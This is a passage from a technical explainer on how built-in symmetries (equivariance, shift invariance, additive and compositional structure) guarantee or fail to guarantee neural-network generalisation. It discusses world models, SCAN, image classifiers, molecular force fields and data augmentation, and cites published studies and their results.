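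The trained convolution also gives correct outputs for inputs outside the orbit, such as (1, 1, 0, 0), because it is linear as well as equivariant. Equivariance and a fit to the training pair guarantee correct outputs only on the orbit. For example, suppose a more flexible equivariant network outputs, at each position, the number one step back plus *c* times the product of that number and the number at the position itself. This function is equivariant for every *c*, and it always fits the training pair because no two neighbours in (1, 0, 0, 0) are both non-zero. It is correct on all four inputs in the orbit, but it turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 1 + *c*, 1, 0), which is wrong unless *c* = 0.

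Errors generalise across positions in the same way as correct answers. If training stops early, with *k*₁ at 0.8, the convolution outputs 0.8 where it should output 1, wherever the 1 appears in the input. The squared error is 0.04 at every position, so comparing positions would not reveal it.

If the target lacks the symmetry, the forced answer is wrong. Suppose the four positions form a line with a wall at the end, so that a number in the last position stays there. The correct output for (0, 0, 0, 1) is then (0, 0, 0, 1), but the convolution that fits the original pair outputs (1, 0, 0, 0). More data will not help, because the new pair requires *k*₀ = 1 and *k*₁ = 0, and the original pair requires the reverse. Minimising the squared error over both pairs sets both weights to 0.5, which gives the wrong output for both pairs. The free linear map can fit both pairs exactly.

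### Equal error in every orientation

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves a similar result for world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change when an agent acts in it. An encoder *E* turns a scene *s* into a list of numbers, its code *E*(*s*). A predictor *P* takes the code and an action *a*, and predicts the code of the next scene, *s*′. Wang measures the relative error over a set of such transitions:

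relative error = Σ ‖*P*(*E*(*s*), *a*) − *E*(*s*′)‖² / Σ ‖*E*(*s*′) − *E*(*s*)‖²

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of the vector *v*. Perfect prediction gives 0, and predicting that nothing will change gives 1.

Wang's Proposition 1 assumes that rotating the scene by *g* multiplies its code by a matrix *R*, so that *E*(*g*·*s*) = *R* *E*(*s*). It assumes that *R* preserves lengths, as rotations do. It also assumes that the predictor respects the rotation: *P*(*R* *z*, *g*·*a*) = *R* *P*(*z*, *a*) for any code *z*. The proposition states that rotating every transition in a test set by *g* leaves the relative error unchanged. To prove it, take one term from the top of the fraction and rotate everything in it:

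‖*P*(*E*(*g*·*s*), *g*·*a*) − *E*(*g*·*s*′)‖ = ‖*R* *P*(*E*(*s*), *a*) − *R* *E*(*s*′)‖ = ‖*P*(*E*(*s*), *a*) − *E*(*s*′)‖

The assumptions about the encoder and the predictor imply that both codes in the difference are multiplied by the same factor *R*. Because *R* preserves lengths, the length of the difference does not change. The same reasoning applies to each term in the denominator, so the fraction keeps its value. The proof does not depend on the values of the weights, so it holds even for an untrained network. It also covers networks that are never exactly right, such as the convolution that outputs 0.8.

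The rotated transitions must also be possible. Turning a scene about a vertical axis does not change how objects fall, but tipping it on its side does, unless gravity turns with it.

Wang builds the symmetry in by making the code a list of vectors in space. Each linear layer takes weighted sums of whole vectors. Rotating the vectors before summing them gives the same result as rotating the sums, whatever the weights are, so training cannot break the symmetry. An ordinary layer can lose its symmetry during training even if its initial weights are symmetric. In Wang's small test with noisy data, such a layer drifted away from symmetry under both optimisers tried, while the layer with built-in symmetry did not drift at all.

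The main experiment used three-dimensional point clouds. Both networks trained only on orientations within a 90-degree wedge about one axis, and Wang then rotated the test scenes into other orientations. The baseline was an ordinary network with 7.4 times as many weights and no rotated copies of the training data (later work in the same preprint adds them). The equivariant network had a relative error of 0.228 in every orientation. The baseline's error was 0.307 inside the wedge and 5.28 in the worst orientation outside it, which is far worse than predicting no change. This is a 17.2-fold increase (the median over five seeds, with a range of 8.1 to 23.2). Wang notes that the equivariant network's constant error only checks the code for mistakes, because the proposition already implies it. The baseline's failure is the informative result, because the baseline could have done better.

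A constant error may still be a large one. In a separate set of runs with three seeds, Wang varied the amount of training data while keeping the number of weight updates at 600:

| Training transitions | Equivariant network, any orientation | Baseline, inside the wedge | Baseline, random rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

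With 512 transitions, the equivariant network's error was still 0.43 in every orientation, about twice the baseline's error on the familiar orientations inside the wedge. One likely reason is that a built-in symmetry can exclude useful functions as well as harmful ones. When Wang made the objects twist one another, the correct prediction involved a product of arrows that the equivariant network's layers cannot form. Its error on familiar orientations was then 0.30, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary network. On unfamiliar orientations, the ordinary network's error rose by a factor of 11.7, while the equivariant network's error did not rise.

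Wang also tested worlds where a force-like term along one fixed axis breaks the symmetry. With 512 training transitions, the equivariant network's error across all orientations rose from 0.44 in the symmetric world to 0.84 in the most asymmetric one. The baseline's error fell from 2.25 to 0.94, so the equivariant network kept only a small lead. This is a milder form of the problem caused by the wall at the end of the ring, since the equivariant network could not represent the added term and could fit only the rest.

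The error depends on the task. On movements that a real robot arm had logged over 40 episodes, the equivariant network's error was 0.003 in every orientation. A larger ordinary network had an error of 0.004 in the original orientations and a median error 11.4 times as high across random rotations. Wang produced these rotations by transforming the logged numbers, so the arm never made the rotated movements. Wang, the study's only author, ran every experiment on a laptop. The errors of larger ordinary networks on rotated movements might differ considerably, but the proof does not depend on any of these measurements.

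### Swapping verbs in SCAN

Symmetries can be linguistic as well as spatial. In SCAN's navigation commands, the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" follow the same rules, so swapping one for another in a command should swap the corresponding actions in the output. Gordon, Lopez-Paz and colleagues built this symmetry into a network in *Permutation Equivariant Models for Compositional Generalization in Language* (2020), hypothesising that the compositional structure of language is a form of equivariance.

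The group can be very small. In one example, the verbs form a cycle, from "walk" to "look" to "run" to "jump" and back to "walk". Each transformation moves every verb in the command, and every corresponding action in the output, the same number of steps along the cycle. One step turns "walk after run" into "look after jump". An equivariant network gives the correct translation of "jump twice" exactly the same probability as the correct translation of "walk twice".

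This covers the whole new-verb split, in which the training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself. A SCAN command contains at most two of the four verbs, so the orbit of any command with "jump" includes at least two commands without it, all of which are in the training data. For example, "jump after walk" is in the same orbit as "walk after look". Any weights that translate every training command correctly must therefore translate every test command correctly.

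According to White and Cotterell, the network that Gordon and colleagues built scored 99.1% on the new-verb split and 15.9% on the length split. The guarantee accounts for both figures. If the network is exactly equivariant, each new-verb test command it gets wrong shares an orbit with training commands it also gets wrong, so the 0.9% error reflects an imperfect fit to the training data. The guarantee does not apply to the length split's test commands, because swapping verbs never changes how many actions a command needs. The orbit of a command with 22 actions contains only commands with 22 actions, so a network that has learned every training command perfectly may still produce any output for a command with 24.

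White and Cotterell cite a model with an added memory, also from 2020, that scored 100% on both the length split and the other split. Its designers trained it to identify the functions that particular phrases express, instead of building in a symmetry between words.

White and Cotterell's network shows how required and incidental generalisation can combine in one trained model. There are sixteen ways to fill the two verb positions in a command such as "walk right thrice after run". Moving both verbs the same number of steps reaches only four of them, so one correct translation guarantees three others. White and Cotterell tracked the probabilities that one of their best models gave to the correct translations during training. At first, the sixteen commands fell into four groups of four, with equal probabilities within each group. Later all sixteen had the same probability, although the symmetry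 requires this only within each group.

The network can generalise because it first decides which word of the command each action comes from, looking only at the class of each word (verb, direction and so on), and then translates that word by itself. Once it matches words to actions correctly, changing one verb affects only the actions that come from it, so the two verbs can vary independently. But the design also allows weights that match them wrongly, so generalisation to the other twelve commands is incidental by the definition used here, although it depends on a matching that one can inspect in the trained network. The model scored 100% on the new-verb split and 28.5% on the length split, where it again had no guarantee of generalising.

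White and Cotterell regard the need to specify the group in advance as a key limitation. SCAN has classes of interchangeable words, but English has few, and even "give" and "donate" are not fully interchangeable. Large groups can also require a lot of computation. *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023) explains that methods for making pretrained language models equivariant had worked only with small groups, because they needed one transformed copy of the input for each member of the group. Its more efficient design performed about as well as the earlier method on an extended version of SCAN with a group of eight members.

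### Downsampling in image classifiers

A whole system is guaranteed to respect a symmetry only if every part of it does. Wang tested this with a simulated pushing task, in which a planner uses the world model to choose actions. When the planner treated all directions alike, rotating the task changed the equivariant system's final error by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree in each of 48 tasks. Wang then used a planner whose permitted actions formed a square instead of a disc, which let it push harder along the diagonals. The world model was still exactly equivariant, but rotating the task now changed the error by up to 34 degrees in individual cases. The average change was close to zero.

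Convolutional image classifiers have a similar weak point that went largely unnoticed for years. In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed an early ancestor of these networks, argued that shifting a pattern would not affect his network's final response because all its layers were convolutional. Much of the field came to assume the same of later networks.

Convolution applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the filter's responses by the same amount. If the network adds up the responses over all positions, the total does not depend on where the object is. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show that this makes a network exactly shift-invariant as long as it keeps the responses at every position.

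To save computation, most networks downsample their filter responses, for instance by keeping only those at even positions in each direction. Suppose a filter responds only when it is centred exactly on a dog's eye. Shifting the photograph by two pixels doesn't affect whether that response is kept, but shifting it by one may remove the evidence for the eye. Networks repeat this step several times. In the classifier InceptionResNetV2, the combined downsampling factor is 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600.

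They measured the consequences on six networks by shifting 1,000 photographs by a single pixel, a change that people cannot see. When they cropped the photographs as in training, five of the networks changed their top label in 5% to 14% of cases. When they shrank the photographs and placed them on a black background, the same five changed it in 11% to 29% of cases. They did not search for shifts that would confuse the networks, whereas researchers studying deliberate attacks do.

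The networks had trained on randomly positioned crops, which may be why they had partly learned to ignore shifts. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed the label of the least typical photographs nearly 30% of the time. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame, so a network can fit their photographs without learning to ignore position in general. The shift invariance that people had attributed to the architecture was therefore largely incidental.

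### Blurring, choosing the grid and the edge of the picture

The standard remedy for this problem in signal processing is to blur the signal before sampling it. By the sampling theorem, regularly spaced samples capture a pattern fully only if there are at least two samples for each cycle of its finest detail. Detail too fine for the samples produces false patterns that change with the position of the samples, an effect called aliasing. Blurring removes this detail. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, added a blur before each downsampling step and found that several common classifiers became more stable and more accurate.

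But blurring does not give a guarantee. Between their convolutions, networks apply non-linear steps, such as setting small values to zero, and these can create fine detail again. Azulay and Weiss give a numerical example, in which a filter responds to the same feature at two neighbouring positions:

| Step | Feature at position 4 | Total | Feature at position 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter response | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
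| Blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |

The blur keeps the totals equal until the final step, where they differ by 6. Without it, they would have differed as soon as the network dropped every second value. Whether the final totals differ depends on the threshold, which the network learns, so blurring works for some weights and not for others. When Azulay and Weiss tested networks with Zhang's blur on small photographs against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They also trained a network without any downsampling on small images. It was exactly invariant and about as accurate as a comparable network with downsampling, but they judged the method too computationally demanding for large images.

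*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) still uses downsampling but chooses which responses to keep based on the image. In a single row, the network can keep either the even positions or the odd ones. Shifting the row by one swaps the two sets. If the network always keeps the set with, say, the larger total, it keeps the same values before and after the shift. With small changes to how the convolutions treat the edges, this method gave every shifted copy of an image the same label, with no loss of accuracy.

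A network that outputs an image, such as a map of which pixels show road, must also return the values it kept when shrinking the image to the positions they came from. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) extends a method for doing this to networks that compute with complex numbers. Its proof of equivariance requires that the network enlarge the image as many times as it shrinks it, and that the rule for choosing which set of positions to keep itself respect shifts.

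Choosing between sets of positions covers shifts by whole pixels. A half-pixel shift gives every pixel a new value, so neither set contains the old values. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) covers these shifts too, by changing the downsampling and using polynomials for the non-linear steps. Squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency, so the designer knows how much fine detail the network must represent, whereas a sharp cut-off at zero creates detail without limit. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies the idea to vision transformers, which have replaced convolutional networks in many uses and are even more sensitive to shifts.

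The guarantee for whole-pixel shifts assumes that pixels leaving one edge of the picture re-enter at the opposite edge, as numbers do on the ring. When a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the frame and something new enters it. The original photograph does not determine what enters, so no transformation of the photograph alone corresponds to the camera's movement, and the argument about orbits does not apply.

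*Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested shifts of this realistic kind. Networks whose design makes them robust to wrap-around shifts still failed 11% of the time after a one-pixel shift. In large models without such a design, including versions of CLIP and DINO that were among the best at the time, the same shift significantly changed the model's internal description of about 40% of test images. Shifman and Weiss propose selecting a crop of the photograph before classifying it. This method can provably reach any desired level of consistency, with some loss of accuracy. In their tests, it reduced failures from one-pixel shifts to under 5% and lowered accuracy by 1%.

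## Built-in and learned symmetry compared

In Wang's main experiment, the ordinary network that failed on rotated scenes had trained on very few orientations. Engineers who know that a task has a symmetry usually use data augmentation, which means adding transformed copies of the training examples, with the correct outputs transformed to match. In the ring example, adding the three rotated copies of the training pair would be enough to set all sixteen weights of the free linear map correctly, and the map would then compute the same function as the convolution. Few cases are this simple. A molecule, for example, has infinitely many orientations, so training can only sample them, and a nonlinear network may treat the orientations between the samples differently.

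A network trained with augmentation can match one with built-in symmetry on some measures and differ on others. The two may have the same average accuracy on transformed inputs, though one needed far more data or computation to reach it. Even when they are equal in accuracy, data and computation, the network with built-in symmetry may be the only one whose answers match exactly for every orientation of an object.

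### Two parts of the error

A formula in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* by Nowara, Rackers and colleagues (2025) separates average accuracy from exactness. Take an input *x* with correct output *y*, rotate the input by *R*, and turn the network's output back by the inverse rotation, *R*⁻¹, so that outputs for different orientations are comparable. Let *m* be the average of these turned-back outputs over all rotations. For squared error and a single output number,

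average error over rotations = (*m* − *y*)² + average of (*R*⁻¹*f*(*Rx*) − *m*)².

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the equivariance error. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and the turned-back outputs in four orientations are 9, 11, 12 and 12. Their average is 11, so the prediction error is (11 − 10)² = 1. The equivariance error is (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5, and the two add up to the average squared error of 2.5.

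In an equivariant network, the second term is zero for every setting of the weights, while the first may be large. Training on rotated copies reduces the sum of the two terms, which tends to make the second small but need not make it zero.

### Rigid bodies

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on simulated collisions. Each scene contained three to ten rigid objects with surfaces made of triangles. The network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict them at a third. The task is symmetric under rotations, shifts and reflections of the whole scene, including the direction of gravity.

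One network was a standard transformer, and the other was a transformer with this symmetry built in. Both treated the triangles as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid whole, so even the standard one had some structure built in.

The first experiment trained every network with the same amount of computation but varied the number of distinct training tokens (here, triangles) from 2 million to 200 billion. Training went over the smallest dataset about 600,000 times and the largest once. The standard transformer fell further behind the equivariant one as the data shrank, but it did as well when it trained on a small dataset for thousands of epochs (passes over the data) with augmentation, which applied new random transformations in each epoch. Augmentation made no difference in a single pass over a large dataset.

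The second experiment supplied practically unlimited data and varied the computation from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. At every budget, the equivariant network's error was about half the standard network's. The standard network's fitted error falls in proportion to *C*^−0.268, where *C* is the number of operations, so it would need about 13 times as many operations to halve its error. In the fitted curves, the equivariant network's lead shrinks from a factor of about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the lead could be constant.

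So augmentation made up for scarce data, but the equivariant network kept its advantage per operation even when data were plentiful. Brehmer and colleagues suggest this is because an equivariant network starts with a smaller family of functions, and training only has to choose within it. However, they counted idealised operations. Their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, and two networks with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time, so someone paying for machine time might save little. The largest compute budget they tested was also about a millionth of what the largest language models of the time used.

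### Force fields

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports that the lead of networks with built-in symmetry widens as compute increases. A constant lead would matter less and less to a laboratory whose budget keeps growing. The networks in the study predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Rotating the molecule should leave the energy unchanged and rotate the forces. The training set had 34 million examples, and most runs used each example once.

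They fitted the power law *L* = *F* · *C*^−γ to the error, where a larger exponent γ means that extra computation reduces the error faster. They fitted a similar exponent for data. The last column follows from γ.

| Network | How it represents geometry | Exponent for computation (γ) | Exponent for data | Fall in error with ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, with no rotation symmetry built in | 0.14 | 0.31 | 28% |
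| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.17 | 0.39 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 0.50 | 44% |
| eSEN | Arrows and more detailed directional quantities | 0.40 | 0.75 | 60% |

The ranking also held when they measured computation in hours on identical processors, which partly addresses the concern about idealised counts. Augmentation did not remove the difference. When they trained on 1% of the data for 100 epochs, the unconstrained network began to overfit, and adding rotated copies prevented this. Its exponent returned to 0.14, the same as with fresh data, but eSEN's lead continued to grow. Adding a penalty for asymmetric outputs, computed on five rotated copies of each example, left the exponent for computation unchanged, and each training step required about six times as much computation.

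Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers should not rely on a network to learn symmetry. Their evidence is strong for eSEN as a design, but weaker for symmetry as the cause of its advantage. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their exponents range from 0.17 to 0.40, and EGNN's is much closer to the unconstrained network's than to eSEN's. Within eSEN, more detailed directional quantities gave a better exponent. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from how richly a network can describe geometry while respecting the symmetry. This fits Wang's finding that an equivariant network did badly on a task that required a product its layers could not form. The networks also differed in depth, and the largest eSEN model had only 3.7 million weights, so the widening lead may not continue at industrial scale.

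### Molecular models without built-in rotations

Some of the most successful molecular models do not have built-in rotational symmetry. The best-known is AlphaFold 3 (2024), which predicts the structures of proteins and of the complexes they form with other molecules. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in an equivariant architecture and used an ordinary one with data augmentation. They report that the developers of a 2023 model made the same choice for generating conformers, the three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take. Both teams were aiming for accuracy, so their choices are good evidence that a leading model does not need built-in rotational symmetry. They are weaker evidence about efficiency, because a model's success doesn't show how well a well-optimised equivariant model with the same budget would have performed.

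VoxMol is a convolutional network that generates molecules by removing noise from a three-dimensional grid of atom densities. Its architecture is equivariant to shifts but not to rotations. Nowara and colleagues compared it with E3NN, a version that is equivariant to both. E3NN was so slow that they could only train one with 0.5 million weights, against 111 million in VoxMol. An epoch took 90 minutes for E3NN and two hours for VoxMol.

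VoxMol learned rotational symmetry easily when its task was to clean up a noisy molecule. Rotating the input changed its output by less than its ordinary reconstruction error, even after training on only 1% of the 1.1 million molecules. An untrained copy did not show this symmetry, so the symmetry came from training. Augmentation made a clearer difference when the task was to predict how far a molecule's shape departs from a sphere. Predictions for rotated versions of a molecule had a rank correlation of 0.95 with augmentation and 0.43 without it.

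Generating new molecules was harder, because the network applies its own output again and again. Each run started from a known molecule, and Nowara and colleagues checked whether rotating that molecule changed the results:

| Network | Stable molecules, original orientation | Stable molecules, rotated | Unique molecules, original orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3NN (0.5 million weights) | 41% | 41% | 95% |
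| VoxMol (111 million) | 72% | 71% | 57% |
| VoxMol, half the data | 75% | 70% | 46% |
| VoxMol (7 million) | 53% | 49% | 90% |
| VoxMol, no augmentation | 66% | 61% | 75% |

Only the full-size VoxMol, trained with augmentation on the full dataset, was nearly as insensitive to rotation as E3NN. It also produced more stable molecules than E3NN, though far fewer distinct ones, but the models differ too much in size for this comparison to isolate the effect of symmetry. Comparing their internal codes is more informative. E3NN gave a molecule the same code in every orientation, while VoxMol gave it very different codes and still produced matching outputs. Nowara and colleagues infer that VoxMol learned parallel, redundant ways of handling the orientations, which may be why it needed so many weights.

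### What scale favours

Supporters of learned symmetry often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit growing computing power tend to overtake those with human knowledge built in. For symmetry, the argument is partly about engineering, because an ordinary network can use the fastest available hardware and software and does not need special layers for a particular group. Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, point out that augmentation works with any such network as long as one can transform the data. If the world breaks the symmetry slightly, the network can learn the exception. Once the network is large enough, the remaining unevenness across orientations may be smaller than its other errors, and it might reach a given accuracy in less time even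 if it uses more operations.

The argument for building symmetry in is that a rotation works the same way in every example, so a network that has to learn it uses weights and training on something its designer already knew. The rigid-body results suggest that this disadvantage persists with unlimited data, and the force-field results suggest that it may even grow. A faster implementation of the equivariant network would increase its advantage.

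Neither built-in nor learned symmetry gives better average accuracy in general, and which does better depends partly on the task. Huang and colleagues cite a 2022 study of spherical images as showing that large networks with enough augmentation match equivariant ones at classification. Nowara and colleagues cite the same study as showing that equivariant networks stay well ahead at segmentation, where the network labels every point of the image. A classifier only has to give the same label in each orientation, whereas a segmentation has to rotate with the image, which is plausibly harder to learn. The rigid-body and force-field studies also required outputs that rotate, which may be part of why equivariant networks did well in them.

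### The unevenness that augmentation leaves

Built-in and learned symmetry differ more clearly in exactness. Wang added a control in which the ordinary network trained on scenes from the whole group of rotations. Its error outside the original range of orientations was then 1.06 to 1.46 times its error inside, compared with 12.7 times in two dimensions and 17.2 times in three for the networks trained without rotated copies. Augmentation thus removed nearly all of the failure, but it did not bring the ratio to 1, the value Wang's proposition requires for the equivariant network. When a planner used the networks to choose actions repeatedly, the ratio for the final error was 1.071 with augmentation and 1.000 with built-in symmetry.

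A companion paper, *Certified World Models* (2026), found even less unevenness in a simpler setting. With augmentation, the ratio for predictions ten steps ahead was between 0.93 and 1.02 over three seeds. In another test, the group was the 64 combinations of six independent two-way switches. An ordinary network trained on about half of them had an error of about 10⁻⁴. The equivariant network, trained on only seven, had an error of about 10⁻³², which is zero apart from rounding.

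For many purposes an error of 10⁻⁴ is negligible, and even a ratio of 1.46 may be acceptable. The ratio measures how uneven the error is across orientations, and a network with uneven error can still be the more accurate one. An ordinary network with an error of 0.25 in the original orientations and a ratio of 1.46 would have an error of about 0.37 in the worst of the others. It would still be more accurate in every orientation than Wang's equivariant network, whose error was 0.43 even with the most training data.

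The unevenness matters more when a small difference can change a decision or when its effects can build up. If a planner rates two actions almost equally, a tiny change in their predicted results can reverse its choice, and later events may then diverge. In a physical simulation, if the predicted energy varies slightly as a molecule turns, the forces derived from it will include a twisting force that does not exist in nature, and its effects may accumulate. An error of the same size would hardly matter in a network used once to rank candidate drugs.

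An equivariant design rules out weights that treat rotated copies of an object differently, so its symmetry is known before any testing. Learned symmetry has to be measured on particular scenes. A ratio near 1 is pooled over many of them, so a few may be much more uneven than the average. Augmentation encourages symmetry on transformed versions of the training data. If a network has learned to treat rotated hammers alike, that is some reason to expect the same for rotated wrenches it has never seen, but its design still permits weights that treat them differently.

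### Averaging over the orbit at test time

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, describes an experiment in which a learned symmetry and a built-in one turned out to be the same computation. The inputs are points in a ring-shaped region of the plane. Their labels alternate with the angle, so that rotating a point by 1/*n* of a full turn never changes its label. Adly varied *n* from 1 to 12, which changes the size of the symmetry group while the exact symmetry remains known.

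All the networks had the same 1,185 weights. The equivariant version runs the network on all *n* rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs. The augmented version also used all *n* copies in training but received only the original point at test time. A third version had the augmented training and averaged over the copies at test time as well. Adly recorded how many training points each version needed before at least three of five seeds reached 80% accuracy. A repetition of the experiment with fresh seeds gave these results:

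| Rotations in the group (*n*) | Equivariant | Augmented in training only | Augmented, with averaging at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | Never reached 80% | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | Never reached 80% | 100 |
| 8 | 800 | Never reached 80% | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | Never reached 80% | 1,600 |

The equivariant and test-averaged versions had identical accuracy after every epoch in all 245 pairs of runs that Adly compared.

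The failures in the third column don't show how ordinary augmentation would have done on this task, because the training was unusual. Augmentation normally computes a loss for each transformed copy, which trains the network to classify every copy correctly. As Adly describes it, this experiment instead averaged the network's outputs over the copies and computed the loss only on that average. Suppose that a positive output means "petal", the point is in a petal, and the outputs for its four copies are 5, −1, −1 and 1. The average is 1, which is correct, so the loss is fairly low. But at test time the network receives only one copy, and it will be wrong for two of the four. The identical curves fit this account, because a separate loss for each copy would normally have produced different weights. The experiment therefore shows that a network trained to be right on average needs the averaging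 at test time.

Adly mainly asked how much data a symmetry saves. Theory developed for simpler learning methods predicts that a group of *n* transformations reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about *n*. In the original runs with *n* = 12, the equivariant version needed 400 examples and a plain network needed 6,400, a factor of 16. The estimate over all group sizes is much less certain. On a scale where the theory predicts 1, it was 1.28, but the more cautious of two intervals ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repetition with more finely spaced training sizes was inconclusive. The firmest result is that a control that averaged over the same number of copies at the wrong angles did clearly worse than the equivariant version. It probably also did worse than the plain network. Even when the correct symmetry saved data, it did not necessarily save computation, because each example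 required *n* passes through the network. Adly, the only author, calls the study exploratory.

It remains to decide whether averaging at test time belongs to the architecture. Write *f* for the network that receives one copy, and define

*F*(*x*) = [*f*(*g*₁·*x*) + … + *f*(*g*ₙ·*x*)]/*n*,

where *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the rotations in the group. The four-way network for photographs of tools has this form, and *F* is invariant for every setting of the weights for the same reason. If the averaging is a fixed step in producing every answer, it is part of the architecture, and correct answers for a whole orbit follow from a correct answer for one member. It makes no difference that an engineer added the step after training, because the definition of required generalisation covers all weights, however training found them. The same weights run without the averaging belong to a different architecture,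 *f*, which has no such guarantee.

Averaging many separately trained networks is another way to approach exact symmetry, but the result depends on how each network was trained.

Making a network's final output symmetric does not bring every benefit of an equivariant design. Adly notes that the equivalence fails for networks whose intermediate layers are also equivariant, since averaging the outputs does not change the inner layers. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averaged their unconstrained network's predictions over up to 32 random rotations of the molecule, rotating each prediction back before averaging. The error fell only slightly, and the exponent for the number of weights did not change. The formula for the two parts of the error may explain this. Averaging over all rotations removes the equivariance error but leaves the prediction error, so it helps little if most of the total is prediction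 error. Their averaged predictions were also not exactly symmetric, because a random sample of 32 rotations is not a group, so rotating the molecule changes which orientations the network receives.

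## Guarantees that depend on the data or the training procedure

The average of many separately trained networks can be almost perfectly symmetric even if none of the networks is. The architecture does not require this, because every network in the group could have weights that break the symmetry. But it is not luck either, since it follows from how the networks were trained. The terms "required" and "incidental" record only whether the architecture permits weights that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. They leave open whether something other than the architecture rules those weights out. A guarantee can cover four different things:

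| What the guarantee covers | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Every setting of the weights | The four-way network gives a photograph the same label in each quarter-turn orientation | A change to the design |
| Every setting that fits a rich enough dataset | An additive model fills in a missing cell of a table | Leaving out data that the proof relies on |
| The outcomes of a training procedure | The average of many networks trained on rotated copies is symmetric | A change to the starting weights or the augmentation |
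| One finished network | A proof uses the network's actual weights | Any further training |

The definition of required generalisation refers to a stated set of seen inputs, so it includes architectures whose answers on other inputs are fixed only once that set is large and varied. A guarantee about a training procedure or a finished network may instead establish success that is incidental, though it can be proved without testing the network on unseen inputs.

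### An additive model

Suppose a model has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of which is 1 or 2, and computes

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*).

Training adjusts four weights, *g*(1), *g*(2), *h*(1) and *h*(2). The training data are *f*(1, 1) = 3, *f*(1, 2) = 5 and *f*(2, 1) = 4. Changing *b* from 1 to 2 adds 2 to the output when *a* is 1. Since *h* does not depend on *a*, the same change must add 2 when *a* is 2, so *f*(2, 2) = 4 + 2 = 6. Every setting of the weights that fits the training data gives this answer, and there are many such settings. For instance, adding 10 to both values of *g* and subtracting 10 from both values of *h* leaves every output unchanged.

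The guarantee depends on which cells are known. If the data were only *f*(1, 1) = 3 and *f*(2, 2) = 6, training would still include both values of each input, but the model could give any two numbers that add up to 9 for the remaining cells. In a table with ten rows and ten columns, the 19 cells in one complete row and one complete column are enough to determine the other 81.

The forced answer is wrong if the two inputs interact, as two medicines may when each is harmless alone but the combination is dangerous. Suppose the true function has the extra term *k*(*a* − 1)(*b* − 1), which is zero in all three known cells and equals *k* in the fourth. With *k* = 4 the correct value of *f*(2, 2) is 10, but the model still outputs 6, and the error can't be detected from the training data because the model fits them perfectly. Adding the fourth cell to the training data reveals the error, but no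 additive model can fit all four cells. The one with the smallest squared error gives 2, 6, 5 and 9 instead of 3, 5, 4 and 10, so it is wrong by 1 in every cell.

### Parts combined by a known rule

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, extend this argument to parts that combine in other ways. They write the true function as

*f*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₖ) = *C*(*φ*₁(*z*₁), …, *φ*ₖ(*z*ₖ)).

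In their experiments, *z*₁ and *z*₂ describe the position, shape, size and colour of two small figures, called sprites. Each *φ* draws one sprite on its own canvas, and *C* lays one canvas over the other, so the front sprite may hide part of the one behind. The model uses the same *C* but learns its own drawing functions. The theorem has four conditions:

- The functions are smooth enough for the proof to use their slopes.
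- Every value of each component that occurs in testing also occurs in training, in some combination.
- Training varies the other components enough to reveal each part completely. For the sprites, every pixel of the rear one must be visible in at least one training image.
- The model's parts agree with the true parts for at least one training input.

Under these conditions, a model that matches the true function on the training distribution also matches it on the new combinations. In the proof, the slope of each component's function follows from how the output changes when only that component changes slightly. Adding up the slopes recovers the function apart from a constant, which the fourth condition fixes. In the additive table, the step from *b* = 1 to *b* = 2 corresponds to the slope.

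Wiedemer and colleagues compared this model with a single network that had about as many weights but no separate parts. They measured *R*², which is 1 for perfect images and 0 for a model that always outputs the average image. These are averages over five seeds:

| Training images | Model | *R*² over all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations | Single network | 0.931 |
| Random combinations | Separate parts | 0.957 |
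| One sprite varies while the other stays at or near a base setting | Single network | −0.500 |
| The same | Separate parts | 0.951 |
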